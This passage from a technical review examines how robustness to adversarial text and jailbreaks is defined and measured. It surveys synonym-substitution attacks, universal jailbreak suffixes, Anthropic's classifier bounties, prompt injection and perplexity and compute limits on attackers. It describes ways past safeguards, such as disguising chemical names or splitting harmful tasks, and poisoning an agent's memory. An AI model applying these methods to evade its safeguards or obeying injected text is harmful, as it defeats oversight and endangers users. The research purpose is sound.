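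Morris and colleagues then used people's ratings to choose stricter limits. TextFooler accepted a replacement word if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original word's. They raised this minimum to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between whole passages, and rejected any change that added a grammatical error.

| Texts | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, stricter limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, stricter limits |
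|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs, first collection | No rating | No rating | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | No rating | No rating | 95.1% | 14.8% |

TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack, but it gained that lead by accepting worse synonyms. When both searched under the same limits, GeneticAttack did slightly better (95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits, 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones).

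The low success rates apply to a small set of close synonyms, so they do not show that the classifiers were robust to changes that preserve meaning. A threshold of 0.98 excludes most faithful rewordings along with the unfaithful ones. Some of the faithful rewrites in Frias's audit would have failed it, though Frias used a different encoder. Morris and colleagues leave open how the models would do against careful paraphrases.

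AdvGLUE, a collection of attacked texts for five language tasks, provides a larger check. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, generated texts with automatic attacks and kept one only if at least four of five annotators agreed on its label and the label matched the original. They report that about 90% of the generated texts were invalid or ambiguous. That figure is too harsh on the attacks, because it includes the 60–80% of texts that an automatic filter had already removed for failing to fool several models or changing too many words. Annotators still rejected 50–70% of the texts they saw, 30–40% for lack of agreement and 20–30% because the label had changed.

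On the texts that survived, the average score of ELECTRA, one of the strongest models of the time, fell to 41.69 from 93.16 on the ordinary tasks, and that of the best model, DeBERTa, fell to 60.86 from 92.67. At least some of the weaknesses were therefore real, but the texts had been filtered to keep those that fool several models, so the fall is larger than it would be on a random sample of valid attacks.

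*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), the largest survey, surveyed 378 people on more than 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. Its headline result is that participants put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class from the expected one, but they did the same with 11.22% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 points. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals.

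Results differed widely between attacks. With two of them, BAE and CLARE, participants chose the expected label only 55.4% of the time, close to guessing. With four others, including TextFooler, they did about as well as on the original texts. The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether participants chose the expected label. This is direct evidence against using a count of edits for this task, at least for texts of up to 50 words.

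In their survey, Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler's texts often changed the meaning, while Dyrmishi and colleagues found in theirs that people still labelled 85.9% of them as expected. Both can be true, because a review can lose much of its sense and remain clearly hostile. An edit can also keep the meaning and change the right answer. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore" when a program sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Preserved meaning is therefore also a proxy for an unchanged answer, though it works well for most tasks.

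### Checks on newer systems

Nobody seems to have repeated these surveys with attacks on the large chat models of 2025 and 2026, but the old attacks remain in use. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) uses TextFooler to test GPT-4o as a judge of long answers. It describes the alterations as preserving meaning, a description that Morris and colleagues had found inaccurate for the same attack.

Many newer studies have a language model write the rewordings. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a model told to avoid negations paraphrases each test question five times, and the researchers then check the results and drop the few bad ones. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) uses a model to check altered questions, but acknowledges that a question's meaning can change even if its answer doesn't, so people also examined 50 questions from each of three collections.

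In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) used reworded questions to attack models that mark the part of a picture a question refers to. To test how well large language models can check paraphrases, they labelled 310 pairs of original and reworded questions by hand and compared the labels with the verdicts of two such models. When one of them, Qwen3-32B, accepted a pair as a paraphrase, it was right only 48–53% of the time, depending on its instructions. It tended to accept riddles, such as one describing "the sauce" as a somewhat fluid component that is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish. Adding a limit on cosine similarity and a check on capital letters and final punctuation raised the figure to 60–67%.

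Part of the gap comes from the strict standard of Zinkovich and colleagues, who rejected any rewording that changed a capital letter or a final full stop. Even so, about a third of the texts that passed the improved check were invalid by their own standard. That share is within the range found in the older studies, although the judge was a far more capable model than any available in 2020.

### The judge can be fooled too

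The trouble is deeper than poor thresholds. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that an attack of this kind involves two neural networks. One is the model under attack, *F*, and the other is the similarity model, *S*, which checks that the meaning has survived. The attack succeeds on an altered text *x′* if

$$F(x')\neq F(x)\quad\text{and}\quad S(x,x')\ge\varepsilon$$

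Both conditions also hold if *S* is wrong and *F* is right. Suppose *F* has to decide whether "Two men are sitting down" follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". An attack changes "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", *S* still gives a high similarity score, and *F* correctly changes its answer to "contradiction". Researchers would record this as a failure of *F*. Morris calls texts that fool *S* "second-order adversarial examples".

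To find out how often similarity models miss a change in meaning, Morris directly attacked the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, and BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token. The attack replaced three words with their antonyms and succeeded if the similarity stayed above the threshold. Morris compared the number of these successes with the number of ordinary attacks that each similarity model accepted, over a range of thresholds. This gave a score between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the similarity model is useless as a check. The Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.383 and 0.730 on nine combinations of task and model, and BERTScore scored lower on all nine, between 0.290 and 0.590. Morris judged BERTScore nearly ineffective for this purpose, although it had done better than sentence encoders on a standard test of tricky paraphrases.

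Ordinary adversarial examples were still more than twice as common as second-order ones, so Morris inferred that most published attacks probably expose real errors. But swapping antonyms is a crude test. In one example it changed "please those who love movies" to "displease those who hate movies", and the two reversals largely cancel out. A more careful attack on *S* might find more failures, or show that some of these were not failures.

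The proportion of recorded failures that are false also depends on how good the model under attack is. Suppose that 1,000 rewordings pass the similarity check, but 20 of them have changed the right answer. A model that rightly changes its answer on those 20 is recorded as failing on them. A weak model that errs on 10% of the other 980 produces 98 real errors, so 20 of its 118 recorded failures, about 17%, are false. A strong model that errs on 0.5% produces about 5 real errors, so the same 20 make up 80% of its recorded failures. A fixed similarity check therefore becomes less reliable as models improve, and the reassuring ratio from 2020 is weak evidence about a model from 2026.

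Searching for failures makes this worse, because an attack keeps any edit that changes the model's answer, including edits that change the text's meaning. *Double Perturbation* (2021) shows the effect on a small scale. Annotators found that a synonym swap left the sentiment unchanged in 85% of ordinary examples, but in only 71% of the vulnerable examples that a search constructed.

Similarity models have improved, but a better model still has to be checked, and if another network does the checking, an attacker can look for that network's mistakes too. *Sentence Smith* (2025) reports that reversing a sentence's polarity confused embedding models in 29.17% of cases. Frias tried replacing the encoder with a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It ranked a faithful rewrite above an altered one with probability 0.831 on the material first used to test the software, but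 only 0.533 on instructions written separately, where guessing gives 0.5.

### People and templates as anchors

The reply is that a person can make the final judgment. Whether two texts mean the same thing depends on how people read them, so a reader's judgment is not another proxy, and the oracle in the definitions above was always meant to be human. This seems right in principle, but human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and people disagree. To calibrate three automatic scores for a single pair of languages, Michel and colleagues needed ratings of 2,100 sentence pairs, each from two people, with a third to settle differences. In AdvGLUE, annotators first had to pass a test for each task, yet their agreement on attacked film reviews was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.52 only after the disputed texts were removed.

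People also can't take part in the search. GeneticAttack queried the model more than 3,000 times for each review sentence, which is too many versions for a panel to judge. Researchers therefore ask people to check only the successful attacks at the end. This removes false successes, but the program might have found valid attacks in their place if it had received the verdicts during the search. On film reviews, TextFooler's success rate in AdvGLUE fell from 95.38% to 8.97% after all the filtering. The lower figure counts only the attacks that survived, so the true rate for attacks that preserve the label could be much higher.

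Templates don't need a panel, because their author fixes the right answer in advance and a program can then generate thousands of sentences. Some rules for editing a text preserve the right answer by design. AdvGLUE includes texts with a random web address added, or with "and true is true" repeated at the end, which needed no annotators. Such rules cover additions that definitions of paraphrase tend to leave out.

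Templates have limited coverage. Wang and colleagues, who built AdvGLUE, note that template methods need linguistic experts to write rules for each task, and that these rules barely transfer to other tasks. A template for film reviews doesn't apply to medical reports. Its labels also depend on its author's judgement instead of a panel's, as with the label for "not extremely bad". Templates produce new sentences instead of every text with the same meaning as a given one, so they test an ability more than they define a perturbation set. Human checks and templates both yield a finite list of approved texts, and an attacker can submit a text that isn't on it.

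## The view that harmful output needs no distance because it is wrong for every input

Every measure of closeness, including a reader's judgment of whether two texts mean the same, compares the attacker's text with an original. Some researchers argue that this comparison is unnecessary for jailbreaks. If a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, any such explanation is wrong whatever the attacker's message says, so it doesn't matter how far that message is from any other.

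### Two kinds of rule

As before, *f* is the model, *C(x)* is the perturbation set around an ordinary input *x*, and *o(x)* is the right answer to *x*. An image classifier is robust if

$$f(x')=o(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and every } x'\in C(x)$$

This rule involves two inputs, so someone has to state which pictures belong to *C(x)*. Without a bound, *C(x)* would contain every picture, and the rule would require the label "cat" for pictures of dogs.

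For the chatbot, let *H* be 1 if an output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The rule is

$$H\big(f(x)\big)=0\quad\text{for every text } x$$

The right label for a picture is input-dependent because it changes with the picture. On this view, harmlessness is input-independent, because harmful output is wrong for every input. A requirement of harmlessness therefore refers to only one input, which can range over all texts without contradiction, so it needs no distance.

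The classifier's rule could also be stated without a distance, by requiring *f(x)* = *o(x)* for every picture *x*, but someone would then have to supply the correct label *o(x)* for every picture. The norm bound avoids this. The chatbot's rule doesn't need *o*, and although the definition of harmful output, *H*, is also hard to write down, a judge can apply it to a finished answer without knowing the ideal answer.

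Gilmer and colleagues laid the groundwork for this view in 2018 by asking whether an attacker has a starting point. They cited earlier work on spam that distinguishes spammers who must get one particular message through a filter from those content to get any message through. Distance from an original matters only if there is one. Someone who wants bomb instructions can type anything, and no third person is looking at the message.

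### How researchers dropped the limit in 2023

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, defined success in almost this form. An input *X* succeeds if isToxic(Gen(*X*)) is true, where Gen(*X*) is the model's answer and isToxic checks it for words from a list. If the model's answers vary at random, the probability of a toxic answer has to exceed some small number. They noted that a user who attacks a chatbot does not need to be stealthy.

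They first tried two existing automatic attacks, which could change up to 30 tokens, on Vicuna, an open chatbot trained to avoid toxic answers. Neither succeeded more than 8% of the time. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, they tested the attacks on an older model, GPT-2, using cases that a brute-force search had already solved. The better attack solved 11.1% of these cases, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Because the attacks often failed even when a solution existed, their failures on Vicuna were not evidence that it was robust.

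Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept pictures along with text, and succeeded every time. They set no meaningful limit on the change to the picture. They reported its small size only to show how easy the attack was, since they saw "no inherent reason why distortion is important" for this goal. They conjectured that a better text-only attack would also work.

A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented one in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program searches for a string of 20 tokens that makes a model agree to a harmful request when added after the request. They optimised a single string on 25 requests and then tried it on 100 others. It succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2.

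Strings computed on open models also worked on commercial ones that the researchers could only query. The table covers 388 requests, and a request counts as broken if any of several strings worked.

| Model (2023) | Plain request | With the optimised strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that still failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded.

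Zou and colleagues suggest that earlier attacks were weaker partly because researchers had focused on text classifiers. Adding gibberish to a film review may change its correct label, so a changed prediction proves little, and researchers had to keep their changes small. They argue that no change to a chatbot's input should make it produce harmful content, which makes the threat model "substantially more clear-cut".

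Judging the output also removes one objection to counting edits, which is that added tokens can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. Zou and colleagues met this problem during their search. A search that optimized only for an agreeable first word could find a string that withdrew the request and asked for a joke instead. A classifier's threat model would need a rule against such strings, but a chatbot's does not, because a joke is harmless output and the attack has failed.

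Developers still cannot meet the rule, although the models of 2023 are out of date and the strings in the study probably stopped working soon after Zou and colleagues warned the companies. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers obtained information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. Success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted fully.

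### A target in place of a distance

Nobody can make a chatbot refuse every harmful request in every wording, so developers have chosen a narrower goal. They let the attacker write anything, but they count an attack as serious only if it is a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works across many harmful requests.

Let *s* be a strategy, which turns any forbidden question *q* into a prompt *s(q)*, and let *Q* be a list of forbidden questions. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". A universal jailbreak exists if

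$$\exists s\;\;\forall q\in Q:\quad H\big(f(s(q))\big)=1$$

Swapping the two symbols makes the statement much weaker, because each question may then have its own strategy. Suppose ten attackers each find a trick that works on only one of ten questions, a different one for each attacker. Together they get answers to all ten, so the attack success rate on requests is 100%, yet nobody has a universal jailbreak.

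The argument for targeting universal jailbreaks is that a single answer is rarely enough to do serious damage. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* quotes Anthropic's researchers, who argue that universal jailbreaks in effect remove a model's safeguards and could let non-experts carry out complex scientific processes. Such a process involves many steps, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each step may give up.

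Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes that defence. Developers write a constitution, a list of principles that separates allowed content, such as recipes for mustard, from forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard gas. A language model uses the constitution to generate thousands of example requests and answers, which are translated and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. These examples train one classifier to screen what users write and another, an attempt to build *H*, to screen what the chatbot answers.

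Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype. It gave them ten forbidden questions about weapons and offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, and none succeeded. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests. A revised version lowered the success rate on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%.

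In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants passed all eight on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal. The conditions favoured attackers, because they could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer counted, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. Still, the 3,000 hours without a success were weaker evidence of robustness than they had seemed, at least for the more permissive systems that a company can sell.

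The successor, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2026), defines universal jailbreaks as "consistent attack strategies that work across many queries". The new system runs a low-compute check on the chatbot's internal activity for every exchange and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

| | Prototype | First generation, 2025 | Successor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
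| Hours of human attack | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 | More than 1,700 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One | None |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused because of the defence | Too many for practical use | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | High | 23.7% | About 1% |

The attacks on the successor exposed one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. This is a strong result, but only for the chosen target. Anthropic does not claim that *H* is 0 for every text. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports Anthropic's view, during the June 2026 dispute over its model Claude Fable 5, that perfect resistance is unlikely to be possible for any current model.

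Other companies offer rewards for the same target. In July 2026, OpenAI's Bio Safety Bounty offered applicants it selected up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak past the company's biology safeguards, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026). OpenAI's general programme for security flaws pays more, up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Gray Swan has also relaunched its public contest, with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading companies, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

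The target does not fully remove the need for distance. A strategy could be a list that prescribes trick 1 for question 1, trick 2 for question 2 and so on, and this list would be universal under the formula. Someone therefore has to decide how different the prompts for two questions can be and still count as the same method, which is a judgment about the distance between texts. In its demonstration, Anthropic rated one of the four winning methods as only borderline universal, partly because the participant had to modify it considerably for some of the questions.

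### Repeated and disguised text

*H* is also 1 when a model repeats a harmful text that the user pasted in. Rando and colleagues note that this reveals no new weakness. The borderline method in Anthropic's demonstration had a milder form of this problem, because the participant had to feed in parts of the answer to pass the last question.

Attackers can also exploit harmful output that looks harmless. In Anthropic's later tests, attackers had the chatbot replace the names of dangerous chemicals with innocent words, such as the names of food flavourings. A classifier that saw only the answer did not flag it. Anthropic therefore replaced its separate classifiers with one that checks the answer together with the request, which more than halved successful attacks by people.

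Both cases show that harm is a property of the exchange and not of the answer alone, so the rule has to become

$$H\big(x,f(x)\big)=0\quad\text{for every text } x$$

The rule now depends on the input, which weakens the claim that harmful output is wrong for every input. But it still involves only one input and no perturbation set, so this change leaves the view largely intact.

### Harmless parts

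A harder problem is that an attacker can divide a harmful task into questions that are each harmless. For this reason, Rando and colleagues doubt that anyone can define what it means never to produce harmful output. Suppose a dangerous procedure has twelve steps, each of which is ordinary laboratory practice on its own. A chatbot that explains each step in a separate conversation follows the rule against harmful output every time, but the user ends up with the whole procedure.

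The rule would have to cover the set of answers that one person obtains, *H*(*f(x₁)*, …, *f(xₙ)*). A company can apply such a rule within a conversation and, with more effort, across an account, but not to someone who uses several accounts or several companies' models. Anthropic's successor detects a related attack, in which the attacker scatters the pieces of a request through a single input, such as a collection of program code, and asks the model to reassemble them. In that case, the classifier receives all the pieces together. Splitting a task over weeks requires no jailbreak, so a reward for universal jailbreaks will not reveal such cases.

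### The same answer for different people

An answer can also be right for one person and wrong for another. This was the central issue in the dispute over Fable 5. Willison quotes Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the US government's report on the supposed jailbreak. By her account, the testers gave the model code with known or planted flaws and asked it to review the code for security problems, but it refused. They then asked it to fix the code, and it did. With further manual work, they turned the result into scripts that tested the repairs.

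Moussouris saw this as the model working as intended, since defenders need to find, repair and test flaws every day, and nobody can remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing code. The government treated it as a bypass serious enough to suspend access for all foreign nationals. The text of the request is not enough to decide who was right, because the same scripts help a defender check a repair and an attacker break into an unrepaired system.

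The case also requires comparing requests, which the view was meant to make unnecessary. The complaint was that two requests with nearly the same purpose got opposite treatment. Whether this was a failure depends on whether the two requests should count as equivalent, and the same question arises for paraphrases.

If *u* stands for the user and their purpose, the rule becomes *H*(*x*, *f(x)*, *u*) = 0, but the text is poor evidence of *u*. Carlini and colleagues recall early attacks on ChatGPT in which the user posed as a researcher who studied harmful output. A model that believes such claims lets the attacker choose *u*, but ignoring them means refusing real researchers. Companies can instead use information from outside the conversation. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models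 could have supported the development of biological weapons.

A small core of content, such as detailed instructions for a nerve agent, should be withheld from nearly every user. The simple rule that an output is wrong for every input works well for this content, and this is where Anthropic and OpenAI have applied it. Computer security and most of medicine and chemistry lie outside that core.

### A theorem against "for every text"

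The other weak point of the rule is the word "every". *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently long prompt can elicit a bad behaviour however rare training has made it. People often shorten this to the claim that prompts can elicit any behaviour that has a non-zero probability.

They treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved and a well-behaved component:

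$$P=\alpha P_{-}+(1-\alpha)P_{+}$$

Here α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Each sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1, and the bad component's average score is at most γ, which is negative. A prompt changes the weights as evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. If the bad component is much more likely than the good one to produce the prompt, the model's next sentence will probably come from the bad component.

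The number β measures how much each sentence shifts the odds. A typical sentence written by the bad component multiplies the odds in its favour by about *e*<sup>β</sup>. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

$$n=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences is enough to bring the model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε.

Suppose that α is *e*<sup>−20</sup>, or about two in a billion, and that β is 10. Each sentence then multiplies the odds of the bad component by about 22,000. The odds are 1 to 22,000 after the first sentence, even after the second, and 22,000 to 1 in its favour after the third. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10 = 2.4, so three sentences are enough. If further training makes the bad component 22,000 times rarer, the attacker needs only one more sentence.

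The logarithm is the worrying part of the result, and it also limits how much a company gains by generating many answers and returning the best one. Choosing the best of 1,000 adds log 1,000 = 6.9 to the bracket, which lengthens the required prompt by less than one sentence in this example. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, helps more, because the required prompt grows in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the attacker also has to write more to outweigh each refusal.

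Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on a chat version of Llama 2. They retrained a copy of the model to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for the bad component. Prompts written by this copy brought out the bad behaviour in the chat model within a few sentences, and an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The behaviours were fairly mild, such as disagreeableness or hostility to immigration. They estimated log(1/α) at 18–30 and β at 5–20, and the formula then gives prompts of two to seven sentences.

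The assumptions require more than a non-zero probability of harmful output. The bad component must remain bad after every possible prompt and distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes. A model that by chance produces a harmful sentence once in a billion answers, then carries on normally, need not contain such a component. The attacker also needs prompts typical of the bad component, which nobody can extract from a real model, although the retrained copy worked as a substitute. The score applies only to the next sentence, while a useful weapon recipe needs many correct sentences.

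Wolf and colleagues mention two ways around the theorem. A limit on prompt length would work in theory, and unlike a limit on edits it needs no original to measure from. But a limit of two to seven sentences would make a chatbot nearly useless. They also recommend methods that control the model while it is answering, and classifiers such as Anthropic's are a version of this. The theorem doesn't cover classifiers, because they can block every answer, whereas a system that returns the best of 1,000 answers must return one of them. How well a system with a classifier protects then depends on the mistakes the classifier makes. The theorem is a good reason not to expect training alone to satisfy the rule for every text, but it doesn't show that a complete system must fail.

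### Prompt injection and the limit by location

In prompt injection, the attacker is not the user but someone who controls part of what an AI assistant reads. Carlini and colleagues write the model's whole input as *P*<sub>pre</sub>‖*X*‖*P*<sub>post</sub>, where ‖ joins texts together, *X* is the attacker's part, and the other two parts are out of the attacker's reach. If *A* stands for the actions that the assistant takes, a rule against injection can be written as

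$$A\big(f(P_{\text{pre}}\Vert X\Vert P_{\text{post}})\big)\subseteq \text{Allowed}(P_{\text{pre}},P_{\text{post}})\quad\text{for every text } X$$

The assistant may take only actions that the trusted text allows, whatever *X* contains. Forwarding an invoice is a failure if the user asked for a summary of the inbox, but correct if the user asked the assistant to forward all invoices. The right behaviour depends on the input, as it does for an image classifier, but no distance is necessary because the threat model limits which part of the input the attacker controls and allows any change within that part.

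The location of added text can matter a great deal even when the amount stays the same. Carlini and colleagues tested an attack that added 30 tokens either before or after the last question in a conversation. On LLaMA, an open model without safety training, the attack succeeded 2% of the time with the tokens before the question and 61% with them after it. On Vicuna, the rates were 6% and 8%. A claim of robustness to 30 added tokens would therefore mean little unless it specified where they go.

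Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) state such a limit in their survey of jailbreaks on AI agents. Their main attacker controls what users type and what the agent reads from outside, but not the developer's instructions, the model's parameters or the infrastructure. They also distinguish where an attack enters from what it aims to achieve. In their terms, an injection counts as a jailbreak only if it gets past a safety policy. An injection that only redirects a permitted task, such as by making a shopping assistant buy another brand, does not count, although it is still an attack on the user.

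The rule also fails in some cases, such as when the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice in an attachment. The amount and account number have to come from *X*, so the list of allowed actions depends on the attacker's text. An attacker can then succeed with a forged invoice that contains no planted instruction.

A more basic difficulty is that models distinguish trusted from untrusted text much less clearly than engineers do. Willison describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models identify who wrote a passage more by its style than by the markers around it. Text that imitated a model's private reasoning could override its training. When the researchers reworded such text to remove this style but keep its meaning, the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%, although the two versions are almost the same to a human reader. A limit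 by location defines exactly what the attacker may do, but current models don't reliably separate the text inside that limit from the text outside it.

The border can also move when an agent keeps a memory between conversations. Mia and colleagues describe an attack that uses ordinary queries to get a text stored in that memory. The agent later retrieves the text during another task, as part of its own notes. To apply the limit to such an agent, a developer would have to record where every stored sentence originally came from.

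## The view that the attacker's fluency or cost should be bounded instead

No current chatbot meets a rule that has to hold for every possible text, and every measure of distance from an original text has the faults already described. Some researchers therefore limit the attacker in ways that don't depend on an original. They restrict the kind of text the attacker can produce, the amount of computing the attacker can use, or the number of tries the attacker gets.

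Cryptographers have long judged security against attackers with limited resources. In a memorandum on secrecy systems, Shannon (1945) distinguished "theoretical secrecy", which concerns whether an opponent with unlimited time could solve a cipher, from "practical secrecy", which concerns how to make a cipher hard to solve even when a solution exists in theory. Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* gives a modern version, in which a system is computationally secure if the best method of breaking it takes at least *N* operations, where *N* is very large. Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor and compare it with the resources an attacker has.

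A password of four lower-case letters, for example, has 26<sup>4</sup> = 456,976 possibilities. A person who types one guess every ten seconds needs 53 days to try them all, while a computer that tests a million guesses per second needs less than half a second. A claim about the password's strength therefore has to state the attacker's resources. It also assumes that the attacker has to guess, and fails if the password is on a note under the keyboard. Cryptographers face the same problem. According to the textbook, nobody can prove any practical cryptosystem secure in this sense, so they base their estimates on the best attack known so far.

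### A limit on fluency

Many automatic attacks produce gibberish, which ordinary users rarely type. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, therefore limit the attacker to text with low enough perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. Earlier filters took the probabilities from a neural network, often the chatbot itself. Their scores were not comparable between chatbots, and an attacker could look for the network's mistakes. Boreiko and colleagues instead use a bigram model, which is based only on how often one token follows another. They counted these pairs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and program code.

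Let *C(v)* be the number of times token *v* appears, *C(v, w)* the number of times *w* comes directly after it, and *V* the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The probability of *w* after *v* is

$$P(w\mid v)=\frac{C(v,w)+1}{C(v)+V}$$

The added 1 gives pairs that never occur a small probability instead of zero. The perplexity of a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, is

$$\text{PPL}=\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

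The perplexity of a window is the typical value of 1/*P* over its seven pairs. Suppose that "drug" appears 968,000 times in the text, that "is" follows it 9,999 times, and that the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The probability of "is" after "drug" is then 10,000 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 100. If "purple" never follows "drug", its probability is 1 in 1,000,000. A window in which all seven pairs have a probability of 1 in 100 has a perplexity of 100.

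Boreiko and colleagues set the perplexity limit at 38,276, which 99.9% of eight-token windows from ordinary text pass. The same share of 27,630 ordinary instructions from another collection also passed. An attack is allowed only if every eight-token window in it stays below the limit. The limit is generous. In the example, a window with three pairs at 1 in 100 and four that never occur has a perplexity of about 19,300 and passes. With five unseen pairs instead of four, the perplexity is about 72,000 and the window fails.

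A defender can enforce this limit, unlike the norm bound on images. A company can compute the perplexity of every message and reject those above the limit, but nobody can tell from an uploaded picture whether someone has changed it by 8/255.

To test the limit, Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests, both with and without the limit. They adapted the attacks to search only among permitted texts. Without this change, the two attacks that normally produce gibberish failed almost completely against the filter.

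| Attack | How it works | Average success, no limit | Average success, within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search (PRS) | Puts the request in a fixed template and randomly changes an added string | 89% | 82% |
| Gradient search (GCG) | Uses a copy of the model to compute an added string | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves a passage that goes before the request | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Has a language model reword the request | 13% | 13% |
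| BEAST | Adds a continuation built from likely tokens | 10% | 10% |

The limit lowered the strongest attack's success rate by only seven percentage points. Both gibberish attacks, once adapted, still succeeded more often than any of the three designed to be fluent. The effect varied by model. Random search's success rate fell from 82% to 63% on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 but only from 97% to 96% on Llama 3.1.

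The fluency limit doesn't affect rewording attacks, because they are already fluent. It also fails to stop plain harmful requests, and rejected only one of the 300 in English. The limit gives researchers a common budget for comparing attacks, much as 8/255 does for images, but it is a weak defence because a fluent text can contain any request.

A stricter limit protects better but rejects more ordinary text. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the limit so that 95% of ordinary text passed, random search had difficulty exceeding a 25% attack success rate on Llama 2. That filter also rejects about one ordinary window in twenty, and a long message is more likely to contain a rejected window because it has more of them.

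What counts as "ordinary" also depends on the text used for the counts, which was officially all English. When Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 requests, the original filter rejected 68.7% of them in Finnish, 37.7% in French and 26.3% in Spanish, but none in Chinese or Korean. They suggest using a more balanced collection of texts, along with tokenizers that suit each language. Without such changes, the filter would probably reject harmless questions from French speakers far more often than those from English speakers.

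Boreiko and colleagues also compared their limit with one based on perplexity computed by the target chatbot. On 50 requests to Llama 2, random search succeeded 62% of the time under either limit, compared with 90% without one. But the attack needed about 4.5 times as much computation when Llama 2 computed the perplexity. They count this against the neural filter, because an attacker with a fixed budget would fail more often and the filter would look stronger than it is. They call this security by obscurity. Someone who judges a defence by its work factor, the effort needed to break it, would instead count the extra computation in the filter's favour.

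### A limit on computation

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports the effort an attack takes as its main result. It gives the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. After ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attack's computation in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Running a network with *N* parameters on *L* tokens takes about 2*NL* operations, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 3.5 trillion for an answer of 250 tokens. One step of gradient search takes far more, because it tests 128 candidate strings and computes a gradient, which they count as three more runs. With 100 tokens per run, that makes 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100, or about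 183 trillion operations. They also count the operations used by the judge and by any model that writes the attacks.

A risk-compute curve shows the share of requests an attack has broken against the average computation spent per request. Suppose each step takes 10 units, and the attack breaks 40% of requests at the first step and another 20% at the second. Every request uses the first 10 units, but only the 60% still unbroken use the second 10, so the average is 16 units for a risk of 60%. The compute to 50% risk is the average computation at the first step where at least half of the requests have been broken, here 16 units. If the attack never breaks half of them within the permitted steps, the figure is infinite.

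The main test used 200 harmful requests, up to ten steps per request and ten repeated runs. The table compares two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with computation measured in trillions of operations.

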